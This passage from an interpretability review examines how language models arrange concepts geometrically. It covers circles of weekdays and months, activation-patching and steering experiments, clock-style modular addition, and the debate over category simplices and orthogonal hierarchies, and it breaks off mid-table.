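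A language model resembles the embedding model more closely, because it predicts other words from the ones in its input. But it has many layers between input and output, so it could give the months perpendicular vectors and use a later layer to look up what each one predicts. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such a lookup table.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with graphs, networks of nodes joined by links. The researchers trained transformers and other models to name a neighbour of a given node. Although the training examples contained only individual links, the models arranged the nodes by their distance in the whole graph. This happened in wide models trained without weight decay or dropout, two techniques that discourage memorisation. When the researchers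 froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the same models could fit the small graphs by lookup. On one small graph, a lookup table formed after two training steps, and the geometry only after about a hundred. Neither a lack of room nor the difficulty of learning a lookup table explains the geometry, which counts against the idea that a circle requires a bottleneck.

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, got a different result. They trained transformers of width 128 to name the next node in graphs of 60 nodes. The networks memorised a cycle perfectly, but the node vectors showed no circle, and the rank correlation between graph distance and vector distance was only 0.04. That correlation is weak evidence against a circle. As the paper describes the measure, graph distance runs only in the direction of the links,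 so a node is one step from its successor and 59 from its predecessor, and even a perfect circle could score close to zero. A chain with two ends also scored 0.04, which is better evidence because an ordered line would score close to 1.

The structure of the data may explain part of the conflict. In Reddy and colleagues' cycle and chain, each node has at most one correct successor and no two nodes share one, so giving neighbours similar vectors does not help the model do the task. They found moderate structure, with a correlation of 0.63, in an irregular graph whose nodes had several neighbours and two-way links. They attribute this to the irregularity, and as a check they also trained on versions of the other graphs with two-way links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that two-way links were important for their large graphs. The months in real text resemble these richer graphs, since neighbouring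 months share many seasonal words.

Current language models have far fewer dimensions than words. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, or 111 tokens per dimension, compared with ten words per dimension in the word-list network that produced the circle of months. Both accounts can therefore predict circles in these models. Compression is the less certain explanation for months and weekdays because they are common words, and common words were among the first to get their own dimensions in the word-list networks.

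### Whether word lists and word vectors are toys too

A sceptic could say that both papers replace one toy model with another. A word list has no grammar or order, and its network only has to reproduce the list. A word embedding doesn't change with context. Prieto and colleagues partly answer this objection with a small transformer, 768 dimensions wide, trained on Wikipedia. It also developed clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to list all the words that had appeared so far at each position, as in the word-list task, rather than to predict the next word.

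The objection is more serious for constructive interference, which requires related features to be active in the same activation vector. A word list often contains several months at once, but when a language model reads the token "Monday", "Tuesday" may be nowhere in the text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) still found the days arranged in a circle at the weekday token in prompts that named only one day, where no other weekday was present to interfere constructively.

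The word-list account could still hold in a modified form. Later positions in a long text probably carry information about several earlier dates, so features such as "this text has mentioned Tuesday" could be active together. The model might also use the same directions for the current word and for words it has already read. The word-list experiments, which have no current word, don't directly support either suggestion.

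The co-occurrence account doesn't have this difficulty. Monday and Tuesday get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, even if they never share a position. Karkada and colleagues also compared their predictions with a full language model, using prompts that each contained one month. They do not prove that next-word prediction in a deep network yields the geometry they derive for word2vec, or show experimentally that changing a language model's training text changes its circle.

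### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Such a test exists for numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, in the original form and in several altered forms. They then examined the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. A linear probe tried to read the last digit of each number, with a score of 0 for chance and 100 for perfect accuracy:

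| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

Much of the structure remained when no sequence contained more than one number, just as the circle of months remained without the month pairs. The surrounding words must have produced this structure. Yet all the models, including the last, had vectors with clear periodic patterns of length 2, 5 and 10, which came from how often each number occurs. A periodic pattern can therefore look the same whether or not the model can use it. Fu and colleagues leave open whether this also applies to weekdays and months.

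The same method could settle the dispute about bottlenecks. Researchers would train language models of increasing width on the same text, once with weight decay and once without, and measure how much more the vectors for neighbouring months overlap than those for opposite months, relative to the vectors' squared length. A PCA plot would not be enough, since it can show a full-sized circle even when the overlaps are close to zero. If compression causes the circle, this difference should shrink toward zero in the wide models without weight decay. If the vectors match the co-occurrence statistics, it should level off at a value they can calculate from the text beforehand.

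Limiting each passage to one month would distinguish less well between the accounts, because seasonal words could preserve the order of the months under either one. It would still test whether months have to appear together, which the word-list experiments leave unclear.

Neither change would rule out that the circle exists for calendar arithmetic. To test this, researchers could scramble the month names consistently in ordinary prose, for example by always replacing "March" with "October", while leaving worked calendar calculations unchanged. A circle in the scrambled order would point to correlations in the prose, while a circle in the true order would point to value-coding features. The models might learn both circles in different planes, so the researchers would have to look beyond the first two principal components.

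## Is the circle of weekdays continuous, and does the model use it?

Correlations in text can explain why the seven weekday names lie in calendar order around a circle, but not whether the points between them represent anything. If the points between Tuesday and Wednesday represent the times in between, the circle is a curved feature, which has no counterpart in the 2022 toy model. If they represent nothing, the circle is just seven separate points, and the toy model fails only on their order and spacing. Another question is whether language models compute with the circle, for example by rotating two steps from Monday to reach Wednesday. Having the days evenly spaced in a plane would help a model do this.

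### Finding circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle, now the best-known counterexample to the idea that features are one-dimensional, by clustering dictionary features. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder would use many dictionary features to cover a circle. Two would be enough to span the plane, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When they trained autoencoders on artificial circles, the dictionary features spread out around the circumference. A cluster of dictionary features at small angles to one another is therefore a good place to look for a multi-dimensional feature.

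The researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and plotted the results along the first few principal components. They looked through about half of the plots and found circles for weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century. All three ranked among the top 30 clusters for irreducibility, a score that combines two measures. When the researchers combined those measures in another way, weekdays and years ranked 8th and 12th, but months ranked 105th.

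For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders, with 65,536 dictionary features for each of three layers. At layer 8 they linked each dictionary feature to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles of weekdays and months, but no other clear examples. In these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. The arcs between neighbouring days or months can therefore be meaningful. But "weekend" often appears near "Saturday" and "Sunday" in text, and that correlation would put it between them even if the model had no continuous scale of time.

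### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct answers on the weekday task and 12 on the month task, so GPT-2 cannot do either, even though it has both circles. This is evidence against the idea that models learn the circles in order to do calendar arithmetic.

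To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers used activation patching, which means replacing part of a model's activations on one prompt with values that belong to another. They took the activations at the token for the starting day, reduced them to five principal components and fitted a linear probe from these to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, because the model might otherwise recover "Monday" from it.

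They did this for every pair of starting day and interval, and compared each model's scores for the old and new answers. In early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

The plane from the dictionary clusters also worked at layer 8 of Mistral, where the new answer beat the old one by an average of 2.01 points, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts. When the researchers applied the same two planes at layer 6, the dictionary plane still gave a lead of 2.32 points, but the fitted plane had no effect. This suggests that the dictionary circle is the more robust description of what the model uses, even though it came from general text rather than the task.

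These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the plane, but they do not show that the models add by rotation. Later layers could equally well distinguish seven separate positions and look up the answer for each. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. But they recorded only the highest-scoring answer, which has to switch abruptly between two days, so this experiment cannot distinguish a continuous scale from seven sectors.

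To test whether the circle is continuous, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They took this as a sign that the model can place intermediate times correctly on the circle, but they did not compare these shifts with those caused by phrases unrelated to time.

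### What lies between two days

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026, along with several other tests, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Such a curve passes through the gaps between days whether or not the model ever produces activations there.

One of Gupta and colleagues' tests measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change to an early activation alters a later one. Earlier work had found that sensitivity tends to be low around activations that a model normally produces and higher elsewhere. If the model regularly used the arcs between days, sensitivity should be about as low there as at the days themselves. The researchers took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation at the weekday token around the curve at layer 2 in equal steps.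 The activations at layer 28 and the predictions for the next word hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps.

They then mapped the sensitivity to small changes in any direction, on the curve and in the plane around it. The sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended outward from the days like the spokes of a wheel.

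The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of the change. For movement along the curve, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times as high in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times as high in GPT-2 XL. Across all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The steps along the curve are therefore clear, but the ratios across all directions give only modest evidence in Llama, and none in GPT-2 XL, that the arcs between days contain activations the model doesn't normally produce. Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies activations that a model normally produces.

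Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might occupy the arcs between weekdays, most obviously time of day. If the hours filled the circle evenly, midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the centre of each day. They gave the model sentences that stated a clock time and then a weekday. The clock time moved the weekday's activation in the expected direction, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

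They also checked whether the small shift inside the plane affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation along the curve, up to halfway to a neighbouring day. On a continuous scale, moving halfway should change the time by about twelve hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length off the curve, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours.

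The arcs between days might also represent uncertainty, with a flight that could leave on Monday or Wednesday placed somewhere between the two. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved inward along one day's spoke as the two days became equally likely. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the prompt left no uncertainty, and their angle to the nearest spoke had barely changed. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because the two groups for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. A plausible reason for a model not to use the arcs for uncertainty is that, in a flat circle, the average of Monday and Wednesday points toward Tuesday, which the prompt rules out.

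Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything else in natural text that might fill the gaps between days. They collected nearly 50,000 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and analysed about two-thirds of them. At first the gaps seemed to be filled, because the activations for a single day scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and revealed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together rather than moving individual days toward their neighbours.

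This is the best evidence that the arcs are empty, because it does not depend on guessing what they might represent. But it could miss text that falls on them. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Monday" cannot reflect a following word such as "night". The excerpts also had to end in the name of a day, which excludes "weekend", the one word that Engels and colleagues had found between two days.

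### Smooth steering late in the network

Five months earlier, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) had reported smooth behaviour in the same model, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They did the same for the probabilities the model gave to each day. Most of the probability went to the right answer and much of the rest to the days next to it, so the probabilities also formed a loop in calendar order.

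Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when straight-line distances between the activations were used instead. The 0.99 is less impressive than it seems because seven evenly spaced points on a circle have only three different distances between them. For months, the correlation was 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line. For letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which have many more values, it was 0.999 along the curve.

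Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one day to another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs along the curve than along the straight line.

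Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer at which each group intervened. At layer 28 of 32, the model has little computation left before it compares the activation with a vector for each possible next token. A position between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gives both words a high score, whether or not the position means anything. After an intervention at layer 2, many layers remain that can pull the activation toward one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues obtained both results on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, with steps when they moved the starting day at layer 2 and a smooth change when they moved the answer at layer 28.

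This reconciliation makes a convincing case that smooth steering near the output is weak evidence of a continuous feature. Depth may not be the whole explanation, however, because the two interventions also act on different tokens. Changing the starting day is no longer useful by layer 22, and the answer does not yet exist at layer 2, so nobody can test the full range of depths on the same token. There is some evidence that depth matters, because in the experiments that started from layer 2, the contrast between days and arcs grew steadily as the researchers read the activations from later layers.

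### Adding on a clock face

Seven separate points could still be useful for arithmetic, since small networks can compute with separate numbers arranged in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30 percent of the possible pairs, and it eventually learned to add the rest.

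Its method, which later papers call the Clock algorithm, resembles reading a clock. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, and three hours is a turn of 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and so has to add angles indirectly, through the identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

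sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is at the angle of the sum.

If the 113 numbers were in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers just above and below it would score 0.998. The network uses five circles with different orders, which prevents such near-ties. Adding one to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it score about −2. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies of these five circles, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies.

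Circles appear in many studies of modular addition, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity, but their presence alone does not show how a network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe networks that average the points for the two numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the total angle, and that line identifies the sum. If the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information, so these networks also need several circles. One of them answered 32.8 percent of sums correctly with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of such circuits and concluded that the supposedly different networks use the same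 algorithm. The networks compute with the circles under either interpretation.

Language models also represent numbers on circles, usually in base 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) notes that earlier work on these circles provided only limited evidence that models use them.

### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B does ordinary addition to find the month six months after August, rather than turning a circle of twelve months. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

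They located the addition by looking for small subspaces that each carry one piece of information. To test a subspace, they swapped its contents between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. At the last token of the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the interval separately. Just after those neurons, they could no longer do so cleanly, but they could swap the answer. This switch happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

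The main evidence comes from swaps between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "six months after August" into a prompt for plain addition, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Such swaps produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month at layer 18. In the other direction, moving a sum from an addition prompt produced the predicted day, month or hour at least 40 percent of the time. For months, it did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

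The sums at layer 18 lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer. Removing them cut the accuracy of plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. At the last token, a circle of weekdays or months for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Engels and colleagues had also found a circle of answers at layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting what the starting day and the interval could explain separately.

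The model's mistakes also count against rotation. On a circle, four months after November is as easy as four months after January. But Llama was much less accurate when the answer fell in a later cycle, for intervals of up to two cycles:

| Task | Answer in the same cycle | Answer in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Part of this gap comes from very long intervals, which are harder in any case. But even when the answer fell in the next cycle, accuracy on months was only 68 percent. For many of the wrong answers, a swap into plain addition revealed the correct sum, so the model seems to have failed at converting the sum to a month.

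The evidence for weekdays is less clear because the days have no agreed numbers. The swaps between tasks worked best if Monday counted as 5. When Feucht and colleagues steered the model by changing the sum directly, the results were most consistent if Saturday counted as 0, and they say they have no good explanation. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, the sums for Saturday to Friday are 10 to 16, which have the same positions as 0 to 6 on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The steering also required a tenfold amplification and largely failed on some prompts, which suggests that later layers don't rely only on these circles.

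Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 and only questions that count forward. Llama 3.1 did better on weekdays than on months. Engels and colleagues used a different version of Llama and different wording, and their model did much better on months than on weekdays. The method might therefore differ for other models or prompts.

The two groups' findings are still compatible, because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token about halfway through the network. The position on the circle can identify the starting day, and later layers can then convert that day into a number. In that sense the model uses positions on the circle as labels for the days, but none of these experiments shows a language model rotating the circle to find an answer.

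### Seven points in order

If the weekdays are seven separate points, they are a much weaker counterexample to one-dimensional features. Llama's circle lacks the intermediate values that Olah thought would favour a multi-dimensional description. The inward movement under uncertainty also fits the older picture of a feature as a fixed direction with variable strength. However, the spokes start at the average of the seven days, not at zero, so each day has its own direction only after we subtract that average.

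A smaller mismatch with the polytopes remains, because only the order of the days and the positive overlaps between neighbours still need explaining. The correlation account explains both without requiring anything to lie between the days. The experiments support this account more than the others, since the evidence from GPT-2 and Llama also makes calendar arithmetic a less likely cause of the circle.

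### A concept without gaps

There are only seven weekdays. Text often mentions Tuesday and Wednesday but has no word for a point a third of the way between them, so representing such a point would do little to help a model predict text. Empty arcs between weekdays are therefore weak evidence about quantities that vary in small steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve where neighbouring values blend into each other, and it has to detect when a line is nearly full, so positions all along that curve are more likely to have a meaning.

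Wurgaft and colleagues include one truly continuous case, a small network trained to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. They fitted a curve to the network's activations according to the car's position. When they steered along the curve, the car in the decoded images moved smoothly up the hill, but when they steered along a straight line, it blurred and then jumped. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and in behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they calculated the "behaviour" from the distances between activations. The images are more convincing, though the network was trained on only one scene and is not a language model.

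Gupta and colleagues name colour as the next concept to test. Colour names have the same problem as weekdays, since a model could have one point for "blue", another for "green" and nothing between them. A useful test would also describe shades without naming them, for instance with numerical colour codes if the model understands them. Researchers could fit a surface to the activations for some shades and check whether it predicts where the others fall. They could then steer an early layer toward one of the left-out shades and ask a question whose answer is not a colour word, such as which of two described objects matches better.

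If the colours form a continuous feature, the answers should change gradually and sensitivity should be about equally low across the surface. Dips in sensitivity at "blue", "green" and the other common names would instead indicate separate points, as with the weekdays. Ages and years would be a weaker test, because text nearly always gives them as whole numbers.

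## Do simplices and orthogonal hierarchies show how models store concepts?

Many concepts, such as mammals, birds and fish, have no natural order, unlike weekdays and colours. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent such categories as the corners of polytopes, and that the levels of a hierarchy are at right angles to one another. These shapes seem closer to the toy model's than a circle of weekdays does, but their corners stand for different things. Critics have also argued that almost any lists of words would give the same result.

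### Choosing what counts as a right angle

Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model, where the dot products between the final activation vector and the word vectors determine the predictions. These dot products don't determine the angles between the word vectors. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every activation vector, all the predictions stay the same, but these two word vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. In the toy model, such a rescaling would change the outputs, because the model uses the same vectors to write features and to read them.

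To settle the matter, Park and colleagues use a causal inner product, which some of them had proposed a year earlier. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as the sex of a person and the language of a text can. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes such concepts perpendicular. In practice, the researchers estimate it by whitening the word vectors:

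g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄).

Here γ(y) is the original vector of word y, γ̄ is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. Whitening rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

The method therefore builds in some right angles. Whitening turns the vectors of any vocabulary into a tight frame, whereas the toy networks formed tight frames only through training. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without rescaling them, the right angles between levels of the hierarchy disappeared.

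### Animal, mammal and dog

Earlier work mostly represented contrasts, such as male and female, as directions. Park and colleagues wanted to represent features with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", as vectors with a length as well as a direction. They require that adding the animal vector to an activation makes animal words more likely without favouring some animals over others. A vector that favoured dogs over parrots would represent a mixture of "animal" and something else.

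They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, while every other word has a dot product of zero, given a suitable origin. They choose the vector's length so that its square equals the shared dot product. A small example that meets these conditions has an animal vector of (1, 0, 0), a mammal vector of (1, 1, 0) and a dog vector of (1, 1, 1):

| Word | Word vector | Dot product with animal | With mammal | With dog |
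|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| parrot | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1, 0), which distinguishes mammals from other animals. Adding the animal vector to an activation raises the scores of "poodle", "cat" and "parrot" by 1 each, so the odds among them do not change. Adding only (0, 1, 0) raises the scores of "poodle" and "cat" by 1, lowers the score of "parrot" by 1 and does not change the score of "car".

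The animal vector is perpendicular to this step, and the mammal vector is perpendicular to the next step, (0, 0, 1), which leads to dog. Park and colleagues prove in general that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Otherwise, making animals more likely would also change the odds of mammals against other animals. For the same reason, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between mammal and bird.

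The category vectors themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.82 between mammal and dog, because each child's vector contains its parent's. Park and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may have trouble separating features that overlap this much, and suggest looking for the differences between parent and child vectors instead.

### Two meanings of "polytope"

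Park and colleagues define the polytope of a category as the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, but so would those for dog, sandwich and running, which the researchers give as an example of an unnatural category.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" proves that the vectors for the values of a natural category form a simplex. Suppose a model can assign any probabilities to three mutually exclusive values. It must then be able to make one value more likely without changing the odds between the other two. If the three vectors lay on one line, no direction along that line would do this, so they must form a triangle. The argument doesn't require the triangle to be regular.

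| | Triangle in the toy model | Triangle of mammal, bird and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | Three independent features | Three values of one category |
| Dimensions the vectors span | Two | Three |
| Position | Centred on zero | Shifted away from zero along the animal vector |
| Reason for the shape | The network is short of dimensions | The model can vary the three values separately |
| Regular | Yes, if the features are alike | Not necessarily |

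The category triangle is not a case of superposition, because its three vectors take up three dimensions, two for the triangle and one for what all animals share. Park and colleagues say their work can partly explain the polytopes found by Elhage and colleagues, but that seems doubtful, since the original toy features were independent and belonged to no category. The two kinds of polytope are most similar when toy features never occur together. A network that arranged three such features as a triangle would produce something like the category triangle with the animal vector subtracted.

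Simplices are also hard to avoid. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, and k points form a simplex unless they fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions. In the 2,048 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2B, a handful of random points always form a simplex. If they are vectors of length one, the simplex is nearly regular, because the vectors are almost perpendicular and therefore all 1.41 apart, give or take 1 percent. The seven days of the week also form a simplex if their circle bends slightly into enough extra dimensions, so finding a simplex does not rule out a circle. A category whose k members fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions, or are at clearly unequal distances, would be more informative.

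### Testing the hierarchy on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues took from it every category with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They fitted each category's vector to 70 percent of its words using a version of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have values similar to each other and different from those of other words.

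They then projected the other 30 percent of the words onto the vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. The results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were much the same.

It is essential to test on held-out words. If we average 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, each vector's dot product with the average is about 4.5 standard deviations higher than that of other random vectors, merely because it is part of the average. Any list of 100 words will therefore look like a category if we test it on the words that defined it. The held-out test is the best evidence in the paper, and it shows that words in a category share something that extends to words the researchers did not use to define the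 category.

The paper's steering test adds less evidence. Adding a plant-to-animal vector of length one changed the difference in score between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for mammals and reptiles was 1.2, so the relative odds of individual mammal and reptile words often changed. As Park and colleagues note, the size of the change does not depend on the text the model is reading. It follows from the word vectors alone, so the test measures their geometry again and does not show whether the model uses these categories when it processes text.

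Some of the same researchers now doubt that adding a fixed vector is the right operation. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that distances between activations should reflect how much the model's predictions differ, which makes the space curved. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs such as "maintain" toward "maintains" by adding a fixed vector, much of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to" partway through. A method that follows the curved geometry moved the probability directly from one form to the other.

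### Feelings and nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post, applied the hierarchy paper's code to other lists of words soon after the paper's first version appeared. One set contained six groups of emotions, and another contained five "nonsense" categories of about a hundred random words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots looked like those for animals. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and joy seemed to be perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions, according to the post.

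Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, expanded the post. They found the same shapes with random word vectors from an untrained model, and explained why with an invented vocabulary. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, and at least six dimensions, so that whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. We now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg, a "lant". If the token vectors have length one and the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, its dot product with a is 1/3, and its own squared length is also 1/3. The blegg vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg, just as the theorem requires, although both categories are made up. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them. With the sum this relation fails, but averaging repairs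 the argument.)

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors would be nearly perpendicular anyway, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that the relation should hold approximately for any categories, even invented ones.

Kiho Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them. He also objected that the emotion plot did not use a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' own lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors. A positive value fits the theory, since joy and sadness would share the vector for emotion. The post's complaint that steering in both directions becomes impossible also seems too strong, because one can steer from sadness to joy, or back, along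 the difference between the two vectors.

### Whether the new baselines answer the critics

Park's reply does not establish that the simplices show how models store concepts. Park argued that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow naturally, and that words should gather at the corners. In the published plots, the words gather only loosely. The plots also use the same words that determined the corners, and nonsense lists pass that test too.

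The baselines for right angles are more useful. Each measures the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent, which should be 0:

| Word vectors | Parent | Words used for each category | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | All | Near 0 |
| Original | Random category | All | Far below 0 |
| Shuffled | True | All | Near 0 |
| Original | True | A separate 70 percent sample | Near 0 |
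| Shuffled | True | A separate 70 percent sample | About −0.2 |

The random parents are a weaker control than they appear. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, points out that two perpendicular vectors of equal length always give a cosine of −0.71 in this test. The cosine is far from 0 for random parents because unrelated categories are almost perpendicular. The control still refutes the simplest form of the criticism, since near-perpendicular categories alone would not give a cosine of 0. A cosine of 0 requires the child's vector to contain the parent's.

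The shuffled vectors show how this can happen even when the vectors carry no meaning. Every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list, so the two estimates share words, as they did for lants and bleggs. Park and colleagues derive the same effect in an appendix. To remove it, they drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category, after which only the original vectors stayed near 0.

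This test is fair but mild, because about 70 percent of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. For averages of random vectors, with a child's list 40 percent as long as the parent's, the expected cosine is −0.21 with this overlap and would be −0.53 with no words in common. Samples without overlap would therefore separate the effect of meaning from that of shared words much more clearly.

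The finding that the words form clusters within clusters survives the criticism. Mammal words lie about as far along the animal vector as animal words in general, even when the vector is estimated from a partly different sample. The right angles add little to this finding. If mammals differ from other animals in a direction unrelated to what animals have in common, that direction will be nearly perpendicular to the animal vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, without any special arrangement.

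### Clusters within clusters from word counts

Correlations in text can produce such clusters, just as they can produce circles. Nava and Wyart found that words occur near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet, with the average association falling roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. A simplified case with four words shows what follows. Suppose each word has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word of its kind and 0.2 with the rest:

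| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
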